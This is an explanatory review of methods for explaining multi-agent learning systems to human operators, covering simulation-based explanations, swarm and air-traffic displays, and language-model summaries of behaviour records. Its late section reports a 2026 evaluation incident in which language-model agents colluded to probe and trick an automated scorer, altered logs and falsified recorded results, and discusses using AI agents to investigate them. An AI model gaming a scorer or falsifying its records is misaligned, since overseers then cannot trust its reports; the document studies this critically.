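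In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Gyevnár and colleagues list 22 questions about these scenarios. Five language models answered them both with AXIS and from the description alone. A different language model, Claude 3.5, rated the answers' correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's description. It also used the answers to predict the vehicle's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing each from four options. The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of questions.

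| Language model | Correctness: alone / AXIS | Destinations predicted: alone / AXIS | Manoeuvres predicted: alone / AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 / 3.23 | 13 / 16 | 13 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 / 3.18 | 11 / 16 | 13 / 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 / 3.59 | 10 / 14 | 6 / 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 / 4.23 | 12 / 15 | 13 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 / 4.00 | 11 / 11 | 13 / 11 |

Correctness improved for all five models. Gyevnár and colleagues report that the smallest improvement was 7.7%, although the printed scores for DeepSeek-R1 differ by about 7%. They also report that destination predictions improved by at least 23% for four models. For GPT-4.1, that improvement amounts to three more correct answers out of 22.

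Without an explanation, the judge predicted about 12 of the 22 destinations and 12 of the manoeuvres. The explanations that four models produced with AXIS improved its predictions of destinations, but only those from GPT-4.1 and Llama clearly improved its predictions of manoeuvres. With DeepSeek-R1's explanations, the judge did slightly worse than with none. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' longer answers mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge.

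The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the draft with the best combined score for correctness and preference, but each model working alone wrote only one answer. Choosing the best of several drafts would raise the average score even if the simulator provided no useful information. Operators could not choose drafts this way, because they would not have the expert's description.

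That description was not always reliable either. In the first scenario, vehicle 0 moves right to prepare for a right turn, but in the preprint's reference text it moves left. A correct answer to the first question could therefore have lost marks.

### Where the explanations failed

The language models mostly ignored irrational driving, as in one scenario where vehicle 1 stops as if to let others pass, then drives on and collides with vehicle 0. Their questions never covered what would happen if a vehicle were made to act irrationally.

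The preprint's results for this scenario, averaged over all rounds, show that a more correct explanation can be less useful. For DeepSeek-V3, AXIS raised the correctness score from 2.50 to 3.67. But the judge predicted every destination and manoeuvre correctly from the answers written without AXIS, and none correctly from those written with it. The scenario had only two questions, so these results don't show how often this happens.

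The language models also had trouble with hidden vehicles. In one scenario, vehicle 0 stops because another car's behaviour suggests that something is coming from behind a building. The models had information that the scene might contain hidden vehicles, but they either missed this cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. The add query could have tested whether a vehicle behind the building would explain the stop.

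Language models can also draw the wrong conclusion from a useful set of simulations. In one round, Llama removed a vehicle it had not tested before and based its explanation on that result alone. Its scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round. Models with up to seven billion parameters only copied text from the description. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose better queries.

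For three of the five models, AXIS lowered the judge's ratings of qualities such as satisfaction and completeness. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might find unnecessary. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings.

### Poor simulators and larger teams

CEMA and AXIS depend on a model of how the other agents would respond. The simulator can run a trained team's real policies, but it still has to approximate the physical world and any people in it. If the simulated drivers always give way, a risky merge will look safe in every run, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

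Gyevnár and colleagues suggest learning a simulator from recorded data if none exists. Such a simulator would be most reliable for situations like those in the records, but questions about alternatives often concern situations that never occurred. Another option is to compare recorded episodes directly, but they may differ in several ways at once. If cars brake more often and change lanes less often in the rain, the records alone may not show whether braking affects lane changes. In some cases the operator could try the alternative with real robots, for instance by switching one off in an empty hall.

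Larger teams offer far more alternatives than anyone could try. AXIS uses five manoeuvres for its vehicles, so with 100 possible starting times, five vehicles allow 2,500 single changes and 200 would allow 100,000. Removing each of 200 agents in turn would take 200 queries, 20 times the limit in the tests. This would still miss the importance of interchangeable agents, like the two ground robots in the rescue, and removing every pair would take another 19,900 queries.

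Gyevnár and colleagues say it is unclear how AXIS would work in settings with many more agents, such as warehouses. One option would be to remove half the robots at once, then keep halving whichever group's removal changes the outcome. This would find one responsible robot among 200 in about eight steps, though each step might need repeated runs. It works only if a single robot is responsible and the others carry on as before, but a team that has lost half its members may behave differently.

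## Showing large groups to an operator: robot swarms and air traffic

Simulated alternatives can explain an event only after the operator has noticed it. Someone supervising hundreds of drones or thousands of flights may miss it, depending on whether the display shows single units, groups or regions. Researchers have compared such displays for robot swarms and built them for an air traffic system with thousands of learning agents.

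### Two displays for 800 drones

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared a display of individual drones with a display of whole groups. One operator supervised four collectives, each a group of 200 simulated drones. Every collective had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres, move its base there, and then do the same from the new base.

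The drones chose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Scouts returned to the base, reported what they had found and recruited others. A collective committed to a site when 30% of its drones supported it, and began to move at 50%. The operator could send ten more drones to investigate a site, tell a collective to abandon one, or order a move once support reached 30%.

The individual display showed each drone as a dot, coloured by its state: uncommitted, favouring a site, or committed and moving. The collective display replaced the dots with one icon per collective. Each icon had four quarters, one per state, and a quarter became brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site had a green half for its value and a blue half for its support. Both displays offered pop-up windows with exact numbers.

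Twenty-eight people used each display. During the task, they answered 12 questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. Examples included which collectives were investigating a site and whether support for a site would fall.

| Average result | Individual display | Collective display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the current situation | 59% | 92% |
| Correct answers about its meaning | 72% | 88% |
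| Correct predictions | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions for the most valuable site | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |

All these differences were significant, though the tests for the decisions again treated each person's 12 responses as independent.

Without an operator, the drones chose the best site about 74% of the time. Operators using the individual display barely improved on that accuracy, though they sped up the choice by about half a minute. Operators using the collective display raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

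The two groups of participants came from different universities and used different software and monitors, so the displays may not account for the whole difference in their results. Participants who used the collective display had slightly less experience with video games and slightly lower scores on a test of spatial reasoning, so neither factor explains their better results.

### Where the individual display did better

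People who saw the individual drones reported significantly lower mental demand than those who saw the collective display. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the collective display may have required more effort because users could not watch the group's behaviour emerge from the drones' movements. Users of the individual display told a collective to abandon its best site less often (32% against 44%), but the difference was not significant.

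The individual display was slightly less cluttered, despite its 800 dots. Objects covered an estimated 30% of the screen, compared with 31% for the collective display, whose users kept more pop-up windows open. They needed the windows partly because the icons left out important information. The blue half of a site's icon showed support only from the collective that favoured it most. Operators couldn't tell from the icon when two collectives favoured the same site, although one of their duties was to keep collectives from moving to the same place.

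Roundtree and colleagues also report that users of the individual display rated their own performance significantly higher, but the researchers may have read the scale backwards. On the NASA Task Load Index, the standard workload questionnaire they used, a high performance score means a poor result. The six printed scores for each display add up to its total workload, which is consistent with the performance score being recorded this way. On a separate questionnaire, users of the collective display rated their performance slightly higher.

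Every question in the study concerned a collective or a site, so the study did not penalize the collective display for hiding individual drones. But a few drones got lost when their base moved and kept exploring a site their collective had abandoned. The site's support then stayed above zero, which may have led operators to repeat the command. Roundtree and colleagues suggest hiding lost drones after a while or reporting the support as zero. Either would prevent the repeated commands, but an operator responsible for all 800 drones might never learn that some had failed to return.

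### When the task or the algorithm changes

How much detail a display should show depends on the task. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to guide a swarm to some places and away from others, and did worse with an abstract display than with one that showed individual robots. In another, which they describe in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), people predicted where a swarm would go next. They were most accurate when they saw either every robot's position and heading or just the swarm's centre and an ellipse around it, and less accurate with the two displays that showed only selected leaders.

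An ellipse may be enough to predict the swarm's general direction, but it would be a poor guide to whether the robot at the edge will hit a wall, because the ellipse may overlap the wall where there is no robot.

In the same paper, Roundtree and colleagues combined the two displays with two algorithms for the collectives. One algorithm could choose a site by itself, while the other could explore but needed the operator to build agreement. No combination of display and algorithm was best overall. A display that suits one set of agents may therefore need retesting when their behaviour changes.

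The drones in these studies followed rules that people had designed, not policies learned by reinforcement. People answered questions about groups better when the display had already counted the members, and this finding probably carries over to trained teams. The icons would be harder to reuse. "Favouring a site" was a state in the drones' program, so the software could count the drones in it exactly. A trained policy has no such labels, so developers would have to infer them, for instance by clustering, and a wrong label would make even a clear display misleading.

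### What swarm experts would ask

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts about a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. Twenty of the experts worked or studied at universities, and about six worked in industry. They read about two problems, one in which the swarm suddenly stopped on its way and one in which it failed to find every survivor. For each, they suggested explanations and wrote the questions they would ask to find the cause.

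| Subject | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Route | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design and training | 5 | 6 |

Nearly all the published examples concern the swarm or a cluster of robots within it. One expert asked how many robots had detected the survivors, and another asked why one cluster was better than another at a task. Faulty sensors were the main subject that could involve a single robot. But the experts were responding to failures of the whole swarm, so the study does not show how often operators would ask about individual robots in ordinary work.

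Communication and hardware account for 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions. The experts often suspected a poor connection or a faulty sensor without asking about it. A display designed only around their questions could therefore leave out some of the causes they considered likely.

Even a question about the whole swarm requires data from individual robots. To report that 140 of 200 robots agree on a survivor's location, the software needs data from all 200. Several experts warned that poor connections could make an explanation incomplete or out of date. A display could show how many robots had reported and when, as in "110 of the 150 robots heard from in the last minute agree", so that an operator would know the count was missing 50 robots.

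The experts also worried that reading an explanation in an emergency would delay the operator's response. They wanted summaries, because the amount of irrelevant information grows with the number of robots. Naiseh and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred filtered explanations to a separate one from every robot. They also cite a study with 100 participants in which whether people preferred to see a swarm as a heat map or as individual points depended on the task. The preferences in both studies come from users, whereas the table above records the views of people who build or study swarms.

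### Thousands of flights that choose their own delays

In one air traffic study, the agents did learn by reinforcement. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) treats every flight that crosses Spanish airspace in a day as an agent. A typical day has more than 6,000 flights, which gives over 200 times as many agents as the largest team in the EMAI tests.

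Air traffic managers divide the airspace into sectors, each with a limit on the number of flights that may enter per hour. A sector whose planned entries exceed its limit is called a hotspot. The day before the flights, staff try to remove hotspots by delaying departures or keeping some flights at lower altitudes. This can create hotspots elsewhere, since a delayed flight also enters its other sectors later than planned.

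In the simulation, each flight can add between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay every ten minutes until it takes off. Its observations include its current delay, the sectors on its route and the hotspots it is due to enter. A flight earns a reward if it avoids all hotspots, and this reward falls as its delay grows. If it enters any, it receives a penalty that increases with the time it spends in them.

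All the flights share one policy network, which estimates the future reward for each possible delay. Training a separate network for every flight would have been slow and unstable. Sharing also means an operator has only one policy to understand, even though thousands of flights apply it in different situations.

On 8 July 2019, the original flight plans contained 82 hotspots, and an average of 4.6 remained when the trained agents chose the delays. On 5 July, a harder day, 38.4 remained. The delays that managers imposed left 81 hotspots on 8 July and 99 on 5 July. Current practice leaves some hotspots for staff to deal with on the day.

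### One minute of delay

Kravaris and colleagues explain the network's choices by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. The surrogate has 11 decision trees, one for each possible delay from 0 to 10 minutes. Each tree applies a series of tests to the flight's situation and ends with an estimate of future reward. The surrogate chooses the delay with the highest estimate. Its fidelity is the share of decisions on which it chooses the same delay as the network.

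The explanation consists of the questions on the path to a tree's estimate. In one example, a flight that already has a one-minute delay adds another minute. The tree for adding one minute lists that the flight is due to enter three hotspots, that the first and third occur in the same period of the morning, that the flight already has a delay, and that it spends 19 minutes in its first sector. The tree for adding no delay lists the sectors of the first two hotspots, the times of the second and third, and the existing delay. Kravaris and colleagues treat the first list as arguments for the decision and the second as arguments against it.

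These lists are hard to use as reasons. A tree applies the same tests whether its estimate is high or low, so "three hotspots" in the first list does not mean that three hotspots favour a delay. The operator would also need to know the two estimates and how they would change if the flight were due to enter only one hotspot. The lists also do not explain why the flight added one minute rather than five.

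Operators would also have far too much to read. If 6,000 flights each make a decision every ten minutes for 12 hours, they make 432,000 decisions. Kravaris and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can become very large and very difficult for people to understand fully. They attribute this partly to the many unpredictable interactions between flights.

### Staff who think in sectors

The system's first users were operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, describe a three-day exercise with traffic from Madrid's busiest days of 2019. The first day was for training. The researchers then observed the staff at work, gave them questionnaires and discussed the system with them.

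The staff found the displays useful and the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They also said the system provided too much information. During normal work, they would not consult the step-by-step account of how it reached a solution, but they thought it could help with training or certification.

The software explained its decisions flight by flight, because flights were its agents, but the staff were used to solving one sector's problem at a time. They asked to see the impact on each sector, with totals such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved. Valle and colleagues conclude that users in flow management prefer to see combined information first and then the individual flights behind a solution.

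A view by sector would not remove every difficulty, because the agents solve the hotspots of all sectors together and the staff had to accept a whole solution or none of it. Suppose delaying ten flights relieves one sector but would overload a second, so the system delays another five flights to prevent this. A manager who saw only the first sector might accept the ten delays but not see why the other five are needed.

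The staff were also willing to do without many explanations if the system worked well. They gave the example of CASA, the program that allocates delays today. They cannot see how it works but trust it because it solves the imbalances. Yet in the July 2019 figures, dozens of hotspots remained after CASA had allocated delays. Trust built through long use may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system performs or how well people understand it.

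Valle and colleagues do not say how many people took part. Their exercise collected opinions without testing whether the staff could predict or correct the agents' decisions, so it is good evidence of which level of description these specialists want, but not of which one helps them most.

### What a regional average conceals

Combining sectors can hide a hotspot completely, as in this invented example.

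| Area | Hourly limit | Planned entries | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North sector | 40 | 52 | 130% |
| South sector | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Both sectors | 80 | 72 | 90% |

A manager who saw only the last row would think there was room for eight more flights. Showing the highest share in the region, here 130%, would reveal the problem without listing every sector. But with hundreds of sectors, the highest share might always be high, so the number of sectors over the limit would be useful too.

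Boundaries in time cause the same problem. An hourly count of 38 flights is below the limit even if 25 of them enter the sector in the first ten minutes. Kravaris and colleagues recalculate the hourly count every 20 minutes, which catches a peak that straddles two clock hours but not a short burst within a single hour.

Averages over all flights hide how unevenly delays are spread. On 5 July 2019, the average delay was 3.3 minutes, but only 1,204 flights were delayed. If about 6,000 flights crossed the airspace, the delayed ones waited an average of 16 minutes and four in five flights did not wait at all. For the trained agents, Kravaris and colleagues also ignore all delays under five minutes. If a solution delayed 1,000 flights by four minutes each, none of those 4,000 minutes would be counted.

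The staff in the Madrid exercise wanted assurance that the system did not favour any airline or country. A map of sectors cannot show this, because one airline could take most of the delays even if every sector were below its limit. The display would also have to group the same flights by airline.

Road traffic raises the same problem, since the average wait in a district could fall while the queue in one side street kept growing. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) cites two papers on explaining learned control of traffic lights.

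### From a sector to a flight

Kravaris and colleagues built displays that let the user move between a rough summary of the whole country for a day and every decision in one sector for an hour.

The first display is a table with a column for each sector and a row for each hour. A bar in each cell shows how many flights enter, with darker shades of grey for longer delays. If the number exceeds the limit by more than 10%, a red line marks the limit. The user can place several solutions side by side, such as the original flight plans and the agents' final choices.

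The second display shows one sector in detail. Above it are the sectors its flights come from, and below it are the sectors they enter next. The user can select a group of flights, such as delayed flights or those whose route changed between two solutions, and then open the record of a single flight. One flight received 100 minutes of delay in 23 separate additions. Another table lists the surrogate's arguments for each of these decisions.

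The group in the middle matters because a sector may have dozens of delayed flights, and opening them one by one would take too long. Useful groups could include flights with the same airline, the same next sector or a delay above 30 minutes. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) makes a related criticism that earlier research on how controllers picture traffic often looked at single tasks or pairs of aircraft and missed the situation as a whole.

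An operator looking at a flight also needs a way to return to the view of the region, because the reason for a delay may lie several sectors further along the route, beyond the neighbours shown in the second display. The surrogate's arguments often include the sector and time of a hotspot, so the software could link each one to the matching cell of the first table. The operator could then check whether the hotspot disappeared after the delay and whether another one appeared.

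### Finding the decision to inspect

In a record of 432,000 decisions, a rule that flags 1% would leave 4,320 to read, and an operator needs a much shorter list. The most useful place to start is usually a result that matters, such as a sector over its limit, which the red lines in the first table show. The operator can then look for the flights that entered that sector because of a delay.

An explanation that starts with single decisions would miss some problems. Suppose eight flights each take a ten-minute delay to avoid a full sector at 8:55. They all enter after 9:00 instead, which raises the next hour's count from 38 to 46, above the limit of 40. None of the eight delays looks unusual, so the problem is visible only in the sector's count. To find where it began, the software could compare the counts before and after each simulation step and mark the step with the largest increase.

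If no sector is over its limit, the network's own reward estimates could help rank decisions. A decision probably matters more if the estimated reward for the alternatives is much lower. Comparing the best delay with no delay would be more informative than comparing it with the second best, which would be misleading because the estimated rewards for nine and ten minutes usually differ little. The ranking could still miss a decision whose importance the network had failed to learn.

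Kravaris and colleagues also suggest looking for inconsistent decisions, on the assumption that similar situations should lead to similar actions. This suits a shared policy, which gives two flights with identical inputs identical estimates. If the flights take different delays, the difference must come from something other than those estimates. In the published tests, this happened by design, because the agents made 4% of their choices by a rule for trying out other actions. At that rate, about 17,000 of 432,000 decisions would be made this way. A display would have to label these decisions, or an operator could spend hours looking for reasons that did not exist.

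An operator who inspects only conflicts would also miss preventive actions, which a policy takes when nothing appears to be wrong. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined when a trained policy changes an aircraft's altitude and when it does nothing. According to the analysis, the policy tended to act preventively as well as resolve conflicts, which led to fewer secondary conflicts. Sampling some quiet periods at random would give the operator a chance to see these preventive actions.

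How far an operator can search also depends on the time available. Flow managers work a day ahead and can follow a delay through several sectors. In a second exercise by Valle and colleagues, air traffic controllers used a different learned system to keep aircraft apart. It looked only ten minutes ahead and updated its advice every 30 seconds. The software listed the conflicts and marked the most severe in red, so the controllers didn't have to search for them. They wanted little more than the aircraft involved, the time left, how close the aircraft would come and the best solution, with others available on request.

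## Using language models to summarise very large behaviour records

A display can show an operator the sector or group where something went wrong, but someone still has to read the decisions behind it. A language model can read thousands of recorded steps in minutes and describe them in ordinary sentences without fixed templates or a list of tasks, but it can also make claims that the record does not support.

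### From trajectories to prose

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) presented a method that summarises a single agent's policy in this way. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to records of any length.

The software first runs the trained agent for several episodes and turns each step into text. It uses one set of rules to describe what the agent observes, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and another to name the action, such as "move forward". It stores these captions with the reward and episode number.

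The software then gives a language model a prompt with four parts: the instruction to summarise the policy, a description of the task, the captioned record and the required answer format. If the record is too long to fit in one prompt, the software divides it into batches and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises the batch summaries, and the process repeats until one summary remains.

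The same prompt produces a different summary each time, so the researchers generated ten and chose one. A second model converted each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ) that represents its meaning. With c as the average of the ten lists, the distance of each summary from the average is

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

The software kept the summary fifth closest to the average. According to Admoni and colleagues, summaries near the average tend to be general, while those further away contain more specific details. The distance does not measure whether a summary is true. An error that appears in all ten candidates will remain after this step, and a correct observation that appears in only one will probably be lost.

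The tests covered nine agents. Seven acted in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and the language model read 50 episodes from each. The other two played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and the model read five longer episodes from each.

### Comparison with experts

Six graduate students who train such agents helped check the summaries of eight of the nine agents. For each agent, three of the students watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries, following instructions similar to the model's prompt. The researchers then divided all the summaries into individual claims. Recall is the share of a student's claims that the model's summary also contained, and precision is the share of the model's claims that a student accepted. Partial matches counted as half.

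Average recall was 0.840 and average precision 0.839. Admoni and colleagues describe both as consistently above 0.8, but recall was below 0.8 for three of the eight agents and precision was below 0.8 for two. For one agent, recall ranged from 0.50 to 0.92 depending on the expert, so the experts noticed different things.

The researchers also used precision to check for hallucinations, which are plausible but unsupported statements. They consider hallucinations minimal, although a precision of 0.839 means that about one claim in six lacked an expert's support. All three experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A video could hardly show this, because the agent receives its whole observation at every step and has no separate checking action.

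The experts compared the claims with a short video, not with the full record, so they could accept a false claim if it sounded right. One of the Crafter agents chose every action with equal probability, but its summary mentions a high frequency of "noop", the action of doing nothing, which should have been no more common than any other. This summary had the highest precision, at 0.929. Counting the actions would have tested the claim about "noop" better than asking experts.

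The performance figures are also weak evidence for some claims. Admoni and colleagues list the claim that an agent "jumps gap consistently" in a world with lava, and cite its 100% success rate as support. MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through an opening in the lava. "Jumps" may be the researchers' shorthand, but the success rate shows only that the agent got across.

### The study with 200 people

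The researchers also recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. They compared the written summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that selects important and varied moments from an agent's episodes. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The written summaries scored higher on all eight ratings, including clarity and completeness, and 75.5% of participants found them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

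A second task tested whether people could use what they had learned. Participants saw either a written summary or a set of clips and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. They did this for three agents. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not significant for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39).

For one of the three agents, people who read the written summary were significantly more confident than people who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate. An operator with this added confidence might check the agent's behaviour less, even though they understand it no better.

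Several participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, which may be one reason for the preference. One believed it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". But the language model was given only captions and rewards. It described one agent as following the wall on its right, which may fit the agent's turns well even if the network contains no such rule.

### A medic and an engineer

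All the published SySLLM tests involve one agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests a different method with two agents searching a building, an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats victims. The method explains one action of one agent at a time, so it does not summarise how the two cooperate. Both agents followed rules written by the researchers, who could therefore check the explanations against the agents' known aims.

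As in the air traffic study, a decision tree imitates the agent. For each action, the language model receives the path through the tree. Zhang and colleagues compared giving the model this path with giving it raw records of states and actions, or no record.

The hardest cases were situations that fitted two strategies: exploring every room first, or clearing rubble and treating victims as soon as possible. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in 20 such cases.

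| What GPT-4 received | Agent that rescues first | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 18 | 18 |
| Raw states and actions | 12 | 0 |
| No record | 14 | 0 |

When given no behaviour record, GPT-4 apparently assumed that a rescue team would start by rescuing. Giving it the raw record did not correct this assumption, even though the record showed an agent that explored first. General knowledge helps a language model write a sensible account, but here GPT-4 seems to have relied on it instead of the evidence.

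The decision path did not always help. When an agent that rescued first had a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted eight of 20 next actions correctly with the path, compared with 15 from the raw record.

Zhang and colleagues observed that laypeople struggle to recognise invented facts, so readers cannot be relied on to catch such errors. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) gives the language model the narrower role of interpreting the user's question, and another procedure derives the conditions for each action from the data. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model to write better explanations, using rewards based on AI feedback. Evaluators predicted the agents' real decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those written by models trained in other ways.

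### Where errors enter as records grow

Fifty episodes of one MiniGrid agent contained about 1,000 steps, whereas fifty 100-step episodes with 200 delivery robots would contain a million individual actions. A summary of that record could go wrong at several stages.

Like feature predicates, the captions limit what a summary can include. If they leave out which robot another was waiting for, no later stage can recover the fact that the two were cooperating. In a real building, software would first have to recognise objects in camera images, and the language model would treat any recognition errors as facts.

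A small sample can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of episodes, a random sample of five episodes will miss it 77% of the time, and a sample of 50 will miss it 8% of the time.

Merging summaries can remove details that the sample included. If one batch's summary includes the detail that robot 6 *usually* stops for people, merging could turn this into "the robots stop for people", which hides the same danger as the group average did earlier. Each round of merging is another chance to lose the detail. If each batch holds 50 items, three rounds can reduce 125,000 items to one summary. A detail with an 80% chance of surviving each round would have a 51% chance of reaching that summary.

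When a record covers a team of robots, the way the software divides it into batches also determines which patterns the language model can find. A batch that covers only one robot cannot show that robot 2 always waits for robot 5, and a batch that covers the whole team for a few seconds cannot show that these two robots swap roles every hour. Grouping the records by corridor would show the waiting but could still miss the swaps.

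The final summary may also add a reason that the record does not support. "Robot 4 waits by the lift to let others pass" reads better than "robot 4 often waits by the lift", but the record might show that it waits there even when no other robot is near. Developers could require the language model to cite the episodes and steps behind each claim, so that software could count how often the claim holds. Admoni and colleagues suggest showing video evidence beside each pattern, which would help people check it but would not show how often it fails. Reasons need a further test, such as having a language model query a simulator.

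### Seventy thousand messages

Admoni and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as language models improve, but the errors still occurred with a 2026 model in a much larger case. In July 2026, about 1,200 language-model agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart, and many of them took part in a security incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to work out what the agents had been doing.

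The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each a very long record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Reading just the messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 194 hours, or eight working days for three people.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. These analysis agents, which often managed further agents, looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They also produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings and was itself too long for the investigators to check in full.

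To chart how activity changed over time, the investigators used a classifier to sort the messages into categories, such as questions and attempts to cheat. It was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the evaluation's automated scorer from attempts to alter logs, so METR combined the two, which made the chart more reliable but less detailed.

In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. This suggests a share of 30%, but the sample is small and the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Random sampling at least makes this uncertainty measurable, whereas passages that an analysis agent selects because they seem interesting cannot show how common a behaviour is.

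METR estimates that its records included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and it had to reconstruct the times of the messages. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they acknowledge that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace.

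### What the investigators concluded, and how sure they were

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators concluded that agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of getting a passing score from the scorer. The security incident seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators also analysed the reasons for taking part that agents gave in their written reasoning. The most common was learning about the scorer, and others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources.

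A separate search of the transcripts suggested that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. This conclusion is less certain, because the analysis agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent described its own work misleadingly, and the analysis agent did not clearly call this deception. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh.

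The analysis agents also made simpler mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time and expect that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They call their answers preliminary and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. A second reading by an unrelated model would be less likely to share the first reading's bias, though both models could still make the same mistake.

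### Written reasons and actual causes

Unlike a team of robots trained together on a shared reward, these agents each had their own task. OpenAI intended them to work separately, although one researcher said training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. They also wrote down reasons that people can read, which such robots do not do.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers, and METR understands that submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But the agents' written reasons showed that they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. An observer who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were not interested in a high score.

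However, the reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it. The agent may leave out an influence, repeat a reason from another agent's message or justify something it would have done anyway. It may also write messages to persuade other agents. Counting the reasons in 1,300 transcripts shows which ones the agents gave most often, but not which ones affected their actions.

One test would be to put an agent in the same situation, tell it that the scorer does not read transcripts, and see whether it still tries to alter them. The investigators could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because they had no access to it.

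## Testing whether an explanation is true to the agents

The reasons that agents write down may not be what caused their actions, and a task summary, a cluster name or a contribution score can be wrong about the agents too. Researchers can test an explanation in three ways:

- A match test compares it with recorded behaviour.
- A prediction test compares it with behaviour in situations that the record does not contain.
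- A decision test compares the choices of operators who have the explanation with those of operators who do not.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an invented example, a team of delivery robots never used corridor B in 100 recorded runs, and the corridor was crowded every time. The explanation that the robots avoid crowds fits all 100 runs, but the real cause is a glass door in the corridor, which their sensors mistake for a wall.

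| Explanation | Match | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots avoid corridor B because it is crowded. | Passes: it fits all 100 runs | Fails: they also avoid the corridor when it is empty | Helps on busy days, misleads on quiet ones |
| The robots never use corridor B. | Passes | Passes until someone opens the door | Helps to plan routes, but not to repair the fault |
| A list of 4,000 sensor readings, with the robots' response to each | Passes | Passes | Fails: nobody can read it in time |

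Many studies use only one of these tests. For instance, running MEASE's summary as a script showed that it worked as a plan. In the user studies of task summaries, participants mainly answered questions about facts that the summaries contained.

### Measuring what people can do

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported no consensus on how to measure whether an explanation is good. Many researchers ask people to rate explanations. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings only measure people's opinions. They want researchers to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. The table lists their main measures, with questions adapted to the rescue robots.

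| Measure | Test | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Prediction | What will ground robot 1 do in the next step? | Can be easy to guess; reveals little about a long task |
| Overall goal | Prediction | Is the team trying to save victims or clear a route? | Requires agents trained on several different rewards |
| Next sub-goal | Prediction | Which task will the team start next? | Has no agreed definition |
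| Counterfactual | Prediction | What would have to change for the robots to leave the obstacle? | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to find |
| Task completion | Decision | How much do the operator and the robots achieve together? | They may succeed without an explanation |
| Conflict | Decision | How often do they block each other or start the same task? | Hard to measure |

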